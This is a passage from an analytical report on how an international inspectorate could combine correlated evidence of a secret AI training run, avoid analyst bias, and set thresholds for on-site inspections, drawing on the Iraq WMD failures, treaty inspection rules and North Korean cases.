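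Majority voting is a poor way to correct for shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Disagreements between models may therefore be more useful than their majority vote, provided that someone goes back to the evidence to find out which model is right.

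An analyst who wants a second opinion also can't rely on simply picking a model from another developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a better way to choose. They measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers to open-ended questions when it processed them together, which shows how many patterns the answers share. Across 38 models and ten other tests, pairs with fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer errors. The relationship was weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2), so analysts can use the measure to help choose between models, but not to certify that any two are independent.

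In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test. They found the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, then removed one model at a time and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was only the third best model alone. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The test covered only 113 questions, so the ranking of these losses is more reliable than their sizes. None of this research used satellite images or customs records, and an inspectorate would have to repeat the test on its own old cases.

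### A procedure for the case file

Analysts should first trace every item of evidence to its origin, recording who first observed it, with what instrument, who passed it on, and which AI model, if any, interpreted it. They should then count items with the same origin as one. For example, if an analyst estimated the number of chips at a site from its power load, the estimate and the power load count as one item.

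The analysts can then draw an arrow from each possible cause to its effects. In the invented case, a secret training run at a hidden site has arrows to the power load, the cooling equipment, the chip surplus and the insider report. An ordinary data centre has arrows to the first three. Press coverage has an arrow to the insider report and arrows from the released model and the power load. Distillation has an arrow only to the released model. Two indicators may be linked if they share a cause other than the violation, or if one can lead to the other. The drawing should also include a rival government and a shared AI model, even if the analysts think neither played a part.

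Next, they group linked indicators and estimate one ratio for each group, based on how often violating and compliant states would show all the indicators in it. The load and the cooling equipment become a single item with a ratio of 4.5. An indicator linked to several groups, such as the insider report, keeps its own line, but they estimate its ratio taking the other indicators as given.

These estimates will be rough. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that a combined result can be quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, and an AI inspectorate would have no past cases to measure it from. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods often do well when data are scarce, because estimating each expert's skill and correlations from a few examples introduces errors. That favours using a few large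 groups over estimating many separate correlations. Where the analysts do need a correlation, experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) suggest having each person estimate it in several ways and averaging the answers.

The last step is to remove one group at a time and recalculate, as Aitchison and colleagues did with models. Removing a group means treating it as if nobody had checked it.

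| Evidence removed | Product of the remaining ratios | Probability from a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 45% |
| Insider report | 27 | 36% |
| Released model | 20.25 | 29% |
| Chip surplus | 13.5 | 22% |
| Power load and cooling equipment | 9 | 16% |
| Power load, cooling equipment and chip surplus | 3 | 6% |

The insider report matters least, so arguing at length about the insider's honesty would be a poor use of the analysts' time. The last row matters most, because a single ordinary data centre could explain all three physical signs, and without them the probability is only 6 per cent. The most useful next step is to find out who operates the industrial site and whether it has paying customers. The analysts could start by asking the state.

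## Analyst bias and the procedures meant to limit it

If the state replies that the industrial site is an ordinary data centre, an analyst who already believes in a secret training run may treat the answer as a cover story, and so as further evidence of guilt. American intelligence analysts made this mistake in 2002, when Iraq explained why it was buying aluminium tubes.

### What went wrong over Iraq

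In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the country's leaders. It concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. All three conclusions were wrong. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructs how the agencies reached them.

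The analysts' initial suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden weapons work from inspectors and failed to account for stocks it had once declared. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. This record could have justified a high prior, and the Commission doesn't fault anyone for suspecting, wrongly, that Iraq still had weapons. Its complaint is that the suspicion hardened until analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

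The mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes was a case of bias. In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA decided they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same material and dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

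Every agency agreed that Iraq *could* make centrifuges from the tubes, and many analysts took this as evidence that it intended to. But the likelihood ratio depends just as much on how likely a country that only wanted rockets would be to buy such tubes, and their exact match with rocket tubes made that very likely. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for. When Iraq said they were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story, which meant that no answer from Iraq could weaken their theory. But if an admission would have raised the odds of a nuclear programme, the denial should have lowered them, at least slightly.

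British analysts handled the same evidence about the tubes better, at least in private. According to The Independent, the Butler Review's official report, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), found that the evidence overwhelmingly indicated the tubes were for rockets. It also found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, was right to consider a nuclear use and had properly expressed its doubts. The committee then left important information about the tubes out of the government's public dossier.

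The main flaw in the claim about biological weapons was that most of the reporting behind it came from one source, an Iraqi émigré code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The estimate attributed the claim to several sources, but the others had supplied only one report each. The agency had declared one of those others a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

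A hundred reports from one person are still one source, but an analyst who multiplied the odds by only 1.1 for each report would raise the odds almost 14,000-fold. The WMD Commission found a milder version of this error in the President's daily intelligence briefing, where repeated items on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

Bias helped Curveball's story survive. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. But part of the failure was that nobody checked him properly, which training analysts to avoid bias would not have fixed. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service saw its job as passing on reports and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible.

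Curveball's reports also influenced judgements about Iraq's chemical weapons, though he had said little about them. Analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had only a limited chemical weapons programme. His reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Commission uses the term "layering" for basing one uncertain judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Readers of the estimate saw two alarming conclusions and could not tell that the one about chemical weapons relied on the one about biological weapons.

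The estimate also claimed that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Analysts based this on satellite images of activity at ammunition depots. They took the activity to be movements of chemical weapons, but it probably involved ordinary ammunition. They also didn't realise that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, which may explain some of the apparent increase. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it started photographing the industrial site every week instead of every three months, then reported a surge in deliveries.

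The agencies also agreed less than they appeared to. The CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from weaker signs, including a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger. The documents behind that story were forgeries, and one of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday.

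Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CIA gave the tubes a likelihood ratio of 20 and the rest of the evidence a ratio of 1, while the Department of Energy did the reverse. Both agencies would multiply the odds by 20 and appear to agree. But if each was right about the evidence it rejected, both ratios are 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. Analysts should therefore compare their ratios for each indicator before they compare conclusions.

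### How a suspicious site could influence the model team

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several habits, such as looking only for evidence that supports a belief or reading ambiguous evidence in its favour. A common test presents evidence that favours first one explanation and then another, and measures how slowly people change their minds. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) review several such studies in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. In one, with nine groups of three students, the bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. In another, with 24 people, those with analysis experience showed less bias at the start than those without. Both studies are too small to support firm conclusions.

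The order in which people receive evidence can also affect how much weight they give it. *Predicting Serial Position Effects* pools earlier experiments on this effect and finds no compelling evidence that it is different in intelligence work. An inspectorate can therefore learn something from experiments on people who aren't analysts. The volume of information, the need to rely on memory and the analyst's accountability for the result probably all influence the effect.

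In one such experiment, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked volunteers to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. Some volunteers saw one signal directly, plus three reports that each averaged that signal with a different one. If the first signal were 100 and the other three were 20, the correct average would be 40. Averaging the four visible figures (100, 60, 60 and 60) gives 70, because all four include the first signal. The volunteers knew how the reports were made and could have undone the averaging, but many did not. Analysts who receive intelligence from several governments have a harder task, since they seldom know what the reports have in common.

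Forensic examiners can change their reading of the same physical evidence when they learn something about the case. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years before. They told the experts that the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the study compared each expert's new judgement with their own earlier one, so differences in skill between experts can't explain the result.

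All these errors could affect the team that examines the released model in the invented case. Suppose the team learns that satellite analysts have found a site large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It still has to guess how much text the developer used, within a plausible range that spans a factor of nine, and may settle on an amount that gives about 10²⁷ FLOP because that fits the site. It may also spend less time looking for signs of distillation, since the site seems to explain the model. The satellite analysts then hear that the model needed about 10²⁷ FLOP and become more confident that the site is a secret data centre, so each team believes the other has confirmed its finding.

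Even a modest effect on the calculation can matter. The model's ratio of 2 came from 30 per cent of violators and 15 per cent of compliant developers releasing a model that looks this expensive. If knowing about a site made the team classify another 10 in every 100 models as suspicious in each group, the rates would be 40 and 25 per cent. The ratio would then fall to 1.6, and the final probability would fall from 45 to 40 per cent. The analysts wouldn't know to make this correction, because the team's report would look the same.

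### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known remedy in intelligence work is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the relevant evidence, draws a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst then removes items that don't help distinguish between explanations, adds up the inconsistent marks for each explanation, and judges the one with the fewest to be the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few items, reports the conclusions, and lists future observations that would change them.

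ACH's scoring rule ignores both the prior probability of an explanation and how strongly the evidence supports it. In the invented case, all five indicators are consistent with a secret run at a hidden site, so that explanation has no marks against it. The innocent combination of distillation and an ordinary data centre has at least one mark against it, for the insider's report. ACH would therefore rank the hidden site first, although under the corrected calculation the state is slightly more likely to be innocent than not.

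Dhami and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just received half a day's training in it. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The correct answer was a tribe with a probability of 46 per cent, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that the characteristics were independent.

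| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant characteristics | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of the 16 whose working was clear enough) |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

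Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. A person guessing at random would have chosen the correct tribe 25 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed its rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Most also counted supporting evidence, which was sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it and not as Heuer designed it. A British defence handbook also departs from Heuer's design by telling analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, which is much closer to a likelihood ratio.

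After the task, the analysts assigned a probability to each of the four tribes. The probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this size.

Whitesmith also found, in a separate trial with an intelligence scenario, that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effects of the order of evidence, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. In the study of 24 people, ACH reduced bias in novices but not in people with experience of analysis.

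Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on real problems, which are messier than the one about the tribes, but this isn't certain. Their task supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, such as the rented data centre in the invented case. That may be the technique's greatest benefit. An inspectorate should keep ACH's list of explanations but replace its scoring rule with likelihood ratios.

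### Other remedies

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' answers far more than ACH did. When researchers adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, the average error across both groups fell from 23 percentage points to 15. The adjustment changes the numbers as little as possible, which usually means taking the same amount from each. Suppose an analyst in the invented case gives a hidden site 40 per cent, a declared centre 20, rented computers abroad 10 and an innocent explanation 60. These add up to 130, so each loses 7.5 points and the innocent explanation falls to 52.5 per cent.

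Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points. Much of that gain came from cancelling extreme answers, and averaging improved randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also helped put the tribes in the right order of likelihood, which it did not do for random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three people, so a small inspectorate could still benefit. Analysts should give their answers before they discuss the case, because otherwise they may all move towards the most senior or confident person's view, and the average will include the same error several times.

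Mandel (2019) recommends that intelligence agencies examine ways of pooling judgements, such as averaging and prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. But he urges scepticism about a claim that an intelligence prediction market forecast more accurately than traditional analysis, and about whether pooling explained any advantage.

Brief training can help if it teaches people to reason about probability. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a course of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. Practice also helped. But tournament forecasters learn the right answers fairly quickly, while an AI inspectorate might wait years to learn whether it was right about a suspected state. It could still practise on known data centres and on models whose training is on record.

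Another remedy is to control the order in which examiners receive information. Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can revise the record later, but the first version is kept. In model forensics, this would mean estimating the training computation and looking for distillation before learning that anyone has found a site. The procedure takes little extra work, and it protects against the change of judgement that Dror observed, even if nobody knows how common such changes are. It can't remove a bias the team already has, such as a belief that this developer always cheats.

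Red teams, which argue against the prevailing view, are popular, but there is less evidence that they work. The WMD Commission supports them and says they must have a licence to be "troublesome", but it calls them an incomplete solution and insists that analysts also test other explanations as they work. It criticises Team B, a well-known exercise of the 1970s, because the challengers only took a harder line. A red team in the invented case should therefore have to make the best case for an innocent explanation, and also the best case for a secret training run somewhere other than the industrial site. Red teams also have to be used. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, recorded a US Senate committee's finding that the agencies had formal ways to challenge assumptions about Iraq but did not use them.

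Stating probabilities as numbers makes all these remedies easier. The 2002 estimate expressed "moderate confidence" in its nuclear judgement and "high confidence" in its biological one, terms the Commission found that readers did not understand well. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues conclude in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* that current verbal expressions of probability are ineffective, and they recommend exploring numbers wherever feasible. One analyst might use "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 85 per cent, and nobody can average words or correct their total. Numbers can look more precise than they are, so the inspectorate should report a range.

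An inspectorate can show an AI model the same file in two separate sessions, telling it about a suspicious site in only one of them. Any consistent difference between the model's answers shows how much that context affects it. This is an advantage over human examiners, who can't forget the site and start again. But a model that passes this test may still share errors with other models or lean towards answering yes, so it shouldn't replace the independent human estimates.

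### Bias in the institution

An international inspectorate will depend on intelligence from governments that are rivals of the suspected state and have a reason to hand over whatever looks incriminating and withhold the rest. If such a government searched for all five indicators and reported only those it found, the inspectorate would be ignoring the absences. In the earlier figures, ignoring absences multiplied the estimated odds of undeclared training by an average of 2.7 for an honest state. The inspectorate should ask every government that supplies evidence what else it looked for and did not find.

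Governments also protect their sources in ways that prevent others from checking them. The foreign service that handled Curveball refused to let American officers question him until 2004. One CIA division chief said that the service's representative had told the CIA privately in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked officially. The CIA's former deputy director did not remember hearing of that warning. An inspectorate would have even less power to demand access, so it should give a report from an unnamed source a low ratio until it can verify some detail itself.

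Secrecy can keep evidence from the people best able to judge it. In September 2002, MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, produced a report so restricted that experts on the defence intelligence staff couldn't see it. The report still played a major part in confirming earlier reports that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry. MI6 withdrew it in July 2003, after the supposed original source denied providing the information. Post-war checks cast doubt on a high proportion of MI6's human sources on Iraq, and one had only passed on what he had heard from others, according to The Independent.

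Pressure from governments can distort an assessment even if nobody orders a particular answer, because people can adjust to what they think their leaders want. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure changed any judgement about Iraq, and the analysts it interviewed all said that it had not. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the inquiry had not established whether White House pressure helped to cause the failure. According to the Commission, the Department of Energy's analyst conceded that the department did not want to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, but denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree that it was.

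FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) argues that political pressure makes estimates sound too certain and discourages analysts from reconsidering them. Leaders who want to win a public argument have little use for a conditional answer. This would be a serious problem for an inspectorate whose member states include the accused and its main accuser. Even legitimate questions can have an effect. The Commission noted that when one senior official kept asking about a subject, the answers went out as new briefings, and the number of briefings could make the subject look more important to everyone else. An inspectorate could avoid this by publishing assessments on a fixed timetable and labelling any answer to a government's question that contains no new evidence.

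The last institutional bias comes from the unequal consequences of being wrong. Officials who miss a secret programme may lose their jobs, whereas a false alarm may only embarrass them. The American agencies had underestimated Iraq in 1991 and were determined not to repeat the mistake. With war approaching in 2002, their analysts moved towards worst-case assumptions without telling their readers. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* reports that Butler detected signs that British analysts also sometimes made worst-case estimates, which were "not always declared as such".

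Small adjustments to each ratio can add up to a large change in the probability. Suppose the invented inspectorate's analysts raise each of the five ratios by a quarter, or about one deciban, as a precaution. This multiplies the odds by about 3 and raises the probability from 45 to 72 per cent. If they instead lowered all five by the same factor for fear of a false accusation, the probability would fall from 45 to 21 per cent. The harm an error could do is a good reason to raise or lower the probability required for an inspection, but it shouldn't affect the estimate itself.

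### An order of work

The IAEA's evaluation groups pool all the information about a state, which helps them notice connections. Dividing analysts into separate teams protects against bias but makes connections easier to miss. The WMD Commission describes both dangers. Critics blamed agencies for failing to share information before the attacks of 11 September 2001, while over Iraq most analysts already knew and agreed with what the others thought. An inspectorate can reduce both risks by having teams make their first estimates separately and then bringing them together.

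Before any team starts, a case manager who makes no estimates should write down the possible explanations and the prior. The manager then decides what each team needs:

| Team | What it sees first | What it sees only after recording an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | The model, its documentation and comparable models | The suspicious site, the chip surplus and the insider's report |
| Power and satellite images | Data on the industrial site, mixed with data on similar ordinary sites | The model's estimated training computation and the insider's report |
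| Chip records | Imports, exports, known resales and declared stocks | The site's estimated capacity and the model |
| Insider report | The interview, the person's access and everything already public | Unpublished findings from the other teams |

The ordinary sites in the second row test how readily the team finds a site suspicious. If it finds half of them suspicious too, its finding about the industrial site is weak evidence. Technical experts should still see everything they need to judge their own evidence. The blinding withholds only facts that could suggest which answer would fit the rest of the case.

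At least two members of each team should independently write down how often they would expect to see the evidence from a violating state and from a compliant one, along with their assumptions and what would change their minds. If their estimates differ widely, the team should find out why before averaging them, since one member may have noticed something the others missed. The team then averages the estimates and checks that its probabilities are coherent.

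Next, the manager shows each team the remaining evidence. The team can revise its estimate, but it has to give a technical reason and keep the original on file. For example, a team can revise because the developer's published weights show that it miscounted the active parameters, but not because the satellite team has found a site of the right size, since the calculation will count that site separately.

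A separate group then combines the estimates. It traces shared sources and estimates the ratios for linked indicators, which the specialist teams can't do while working apart. It must also attach an identifier to every original report, so that if a source turns out to be a fabricator, the group can find and recalculate every assessment that used the source's reports. A red team challenges the result before it goes to governments, and the file records any dissent alongside the indicator it concerns.

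The inspectorate should keep the first and revised estimates after it closes the case. If an inspection later establishes what happened at the site, the inspectorate can compare both sets of estimates with the findings to see whether the teams' estimates became more accurate after they saw the rest of the evidence, or only more similar to each other.

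## Deciding when the case justifies an inspection

After correcting for shared errors and distillation, the analysts in the invented case put the probability of an undeclared training run at 45 per cent. Whether that justifies an inspection depends on how much a visit would achieve if the state is cheating and how much harm it would do if the state is honest.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *B* the benefit of inspecting a violator and *C* the cost of inspecting an innocent state, both compared with doing nothing. On average, an inspection is worth:

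*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the inspection threshold. In the invented case, *B* is four times *C*, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

| How the analysts combined the indicators | From a 2% prior | From a 0.5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| As if independent | 96%: inspect | 84%: inspect |
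| Corrected for links | 71%: inspect | 38%: inspect |
| Also allowing for distillation | 45%: inspect | 17%: don't inspect |

The corrections reverse the decision with the lower prior but don't change it with the higher one. With the final combined ratio of 40.5, any prior above about 0.6 per cent is enough to pass the threshold. Governments therefore only have to agree on whether the prior is above that level, not on its exact value.

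An inspection needs less than proof of guilt because a wasted visit does much less harm than a wrongful punishment. The same formula gives the threshold for each decision. If punishing an innocent state did nine times as much harm as punishing a guilty one did good, punishment would require a 90 per cent probability of guilt. If the probability is 45 per cent, the inspectorate has good reason to inspect but should not accuse anyone.

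The formula is easy to abuse, since anyone who fears a catastrophe can make *B* as large as they like. If *B* were more than 49 times *C*, the threshold would drop below 2 per cent, and the prior would justify inspecting the state without any evidence. Panda and McKeon warn against such worst-case thinking in verification, and observe that governments find it harder to set worst cases aside as the stakes of a technology rise. Members of an agreement would do well to settle on a rough value for *B* ÷ *C* before they have a suspect.

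### What changes the benefit and the cost

*B* is an average, because a visit to a violator can fail. Suppose a secret run, if there is one, has a 75 per cent chance of being at the industrial site, and inspectors who go to the right site have an 80 per cent chance of recognising what happened there. The visit then succeeds 60 per cent of the time. In units of *C*, let success be worth 8 and failure −2. Failure has a negative value because a cheating state can use a clean result as cover. *B* is then 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.

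The next table keeps these units and changes one circumstance at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Circumstance | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The state has time to move evidence, which halves the chance of success | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Inspectors could learn valuable secrets | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Restricted access halves the cost and lowers the chance of success to 50% | 3 | 0.5 | 14% |
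| Several recent inspections found nothing | 4 | 1.5 | 27% |

The removal of evidence before inspectors arrive has the largest effect here. It raises the threshold to 50 per cent, so the hypothetical case no longer meets it. Inspecting soon can therefore be more useful than spending another month on analysis.

Espionage is the main reason *C* exceeds the cost of travel. Daley notes that the inspections proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks offered opportunities for spying as well as reassurance. Inspectors in a data centre might see how a company connects its chips, who its customers are or what its code does. Daley adds that better AI analysis increases the risk by letting inspectors infer more from what they see. Restricting access lowers the threshold to 14 per cent in the table, but if it cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent.

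A rival government may count learning the other side's secrets as a benefit. *C* could then be negative for that government, which would favour an inspection whatever the probability of undeclared training. *C* should therefore be the technical body's estimate of the total cost to all members.

False alarms are unavoidable with a low threshold. If the inspectorate acted on ten cases that each had a probability of 20 per cent, it should expect eight of the states to be innocent. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, recounts that before 1991 the IAEA's inspection goals included both a probability of detection, to be kept as high as possible, and a probability of false alarm, to be kept as low as possible. With evidence of a given quality, lowering the threshold to catch more violators also means visiting more innocent states. A clean result will do less damage to an inspectorate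 that has explained this before its first visit. An innocent state that wants to clear its name can also welcome a clean result, which lowers *C*.

A state may also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a procedural violation, and that other members could presume it hides a substantive one. How far a refusal should raise the probability of a violation depends on how often innocent states refuse. If half of violators and a tenth of innocent states would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the probability rises from 45 to 81 per cent. If a quarter of innocent states would refuse because the site has military secrets, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 62 per cent. If refusal is itself a breach, members can respond without settling which figure is correct. If nothing happens to states that refuse, violators will refuse, and *B*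 will be close to zero.

Before requesting a visit, the inspectorate can ask who runs the industrial site and for whom. Suppose that 90 per cent of innocent states could give a convincing answer, backed by contracts and customers, and that 20 per cent of violators could fake one. A convincing answer would lower the probability of a violation to 16 per cent, below the threshold, and a poor one would raise it to 87 per cent. The question is worth asking, but it also warns a guilty state, which could then hide evidence. A short deadline and a demand to preserve records would reduce that risk.

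### The rules in three treaties

Three existing systems let an international body inspect a place on suspicion. They differ most in who has to be persuaded.

| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | Nuclear test ban treaty on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | The agency | Any member state | Any member state |
| Who decides | The agency, after consulting the state; the Board can declare access essential and urgent | It goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for it |
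| Evidence | Any information relevant to safeguards, including intelligence from states | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations or states' own technical sensors |
| Use | Two attempts by late 2010 | None known | None, because the treaty is not in force |

Under the North Korean safeguards agreement, the IAEA may make a special inspection if the information it has "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities" (quoted in *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). It doesn't have to show that a violation is likely. An AI agreement could copy this wording, which would let the inspectorate request a visit without accusing anyone of cheating.

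The agency has rarely used this power. In the early 1990s its Board decided that special inspections should take place only on rare occasions. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010), formerly the agency's head of safeguards, counted two attempts up to then, one in Romania in 1992 to verify experiments under the fallen communist government and one in North Korea. He argued that people had misread the Board's decision. Special inspections would be rare because most states comply, he said, and that was no reason to avoid one when it was needed.

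Romania was the easy case because its new government had reported the experiments itself and asked for the inspection, according to Heinonen's 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members call the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, so abstaining in effect helps the inspection go ahead. Under the test ban treaty, an abstention counts against the inspection, and 22 members can prevent it by doing nothing.

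The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule looks much better for catching cheats, yet no state is known to have used it since the convention took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that the government making the request stakes its reputation on the result and invites a request in return. A voting rule can't remove those risks. Letting the technical body make the request, as the IAEA does, might help, because no single government would have to be the accuser.

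The treaties also differ on secret intelligence. The test ban treaty accepts evidence from a state's own satellites and sensors if the state obtained it lawfully, but its list doesn't include reports from spies or whistleblowers. The IAEA has no such restriction. UNIDIR explains that the agency lacks the intelligence capabilities usually needed to find secret nuclear sites, so it combines what governments tell it with its own findings. An AI inspectorate would need the same freedom to use reports from spies and whistleblowers, because only an insider is likely to expose a secret run in a declared data centre.

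Under the chemical convention, the inspected state has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to start recording every vehicle that leaves the area. A similar rule for AI inspections would help detect the removal of servers, though not the deletion of files.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material in May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and by July they had found that the plutonium did not match the history North Korea had given for the fuel, and that the plutonium and waste did not match each other as products of a single operation.

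The other indicator came from American satellite photographs, which appeared to show North Korea hiding two waste stores near the plant. In September, North Korea briefly let agency officials into two places they had asked about. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the other was a building under military control, where the officials saw only the ground floor. The agency later received information that the building also had an underground level.

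The two mismatches in the samples were not independent, since a contaminated sample or a badly kept logbook might have produced both. The samples and the photographs were much more independent. Agency inspectors had collected the samples themselves, and a laboratory mistake could not explain why the photographs showed a building over a waste store. However, the photographs came from a hostile government that had chosen what to pass on.

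North Korea objected that the agency was using information from a third party and that the sites were military. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. It could make this strong reply only because its inspectors had evidence of their own.

On 9 February 1993, after months of talks, the agency formally requested access to two sites and to further records. The Board declared the access essential and urgent on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance. The Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had not diverted plutonium to weapons, but it did not find that diversion had occurred. A request on grounds of inadequate information thus led to a formal finding without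 anyone proving the original suspicion.

The agency was right to ask for access, but it had no means of getting in, and the request failed. In June 1993 North Korea suspended its departure from the treaty, a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which stopped inspectors from checking the fuel's history, according to an IAEA fact sheet. That October it agreed with the United States to stay in the treaty and freeze its reactor programme. It announced its withdrawal again with effect from January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

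### Kumchang-ri, 1998–99

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found thousands of people digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, near North Korea's main nuclear centre. Officials suspected a secret reactor or plutonium plant, which would have broken the 1994 freeze. An American envoy said in November that the evidence was compelling, but his government soon softened this to a strong suspicion.

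The size of the tunnels, the number of workers and the secrecy made up much of the evidence, but all three would follow from a government building anything large and important underground. North Korea has thousands of military tunnels, so an explanation that didn't breach the nuclear agreement was common. An analyst who counted each feature as separate evidence would have made the same error as one who multiplied the ratios for the power load and the cooling equipment in the invented case.

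The United States negotiated directly with North Korea, which at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to let Americans in, while the United States promised to improve relations and announced food aid and a potato-growing project. US officials denied that this was payment. The Americans visited in May and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The US State Department concluded that the complex contained no reactor or plutonium plant and that its layout was unsuitable for the kind of reactor North Korea had. Americans visited again in 2000 and found nothing new.

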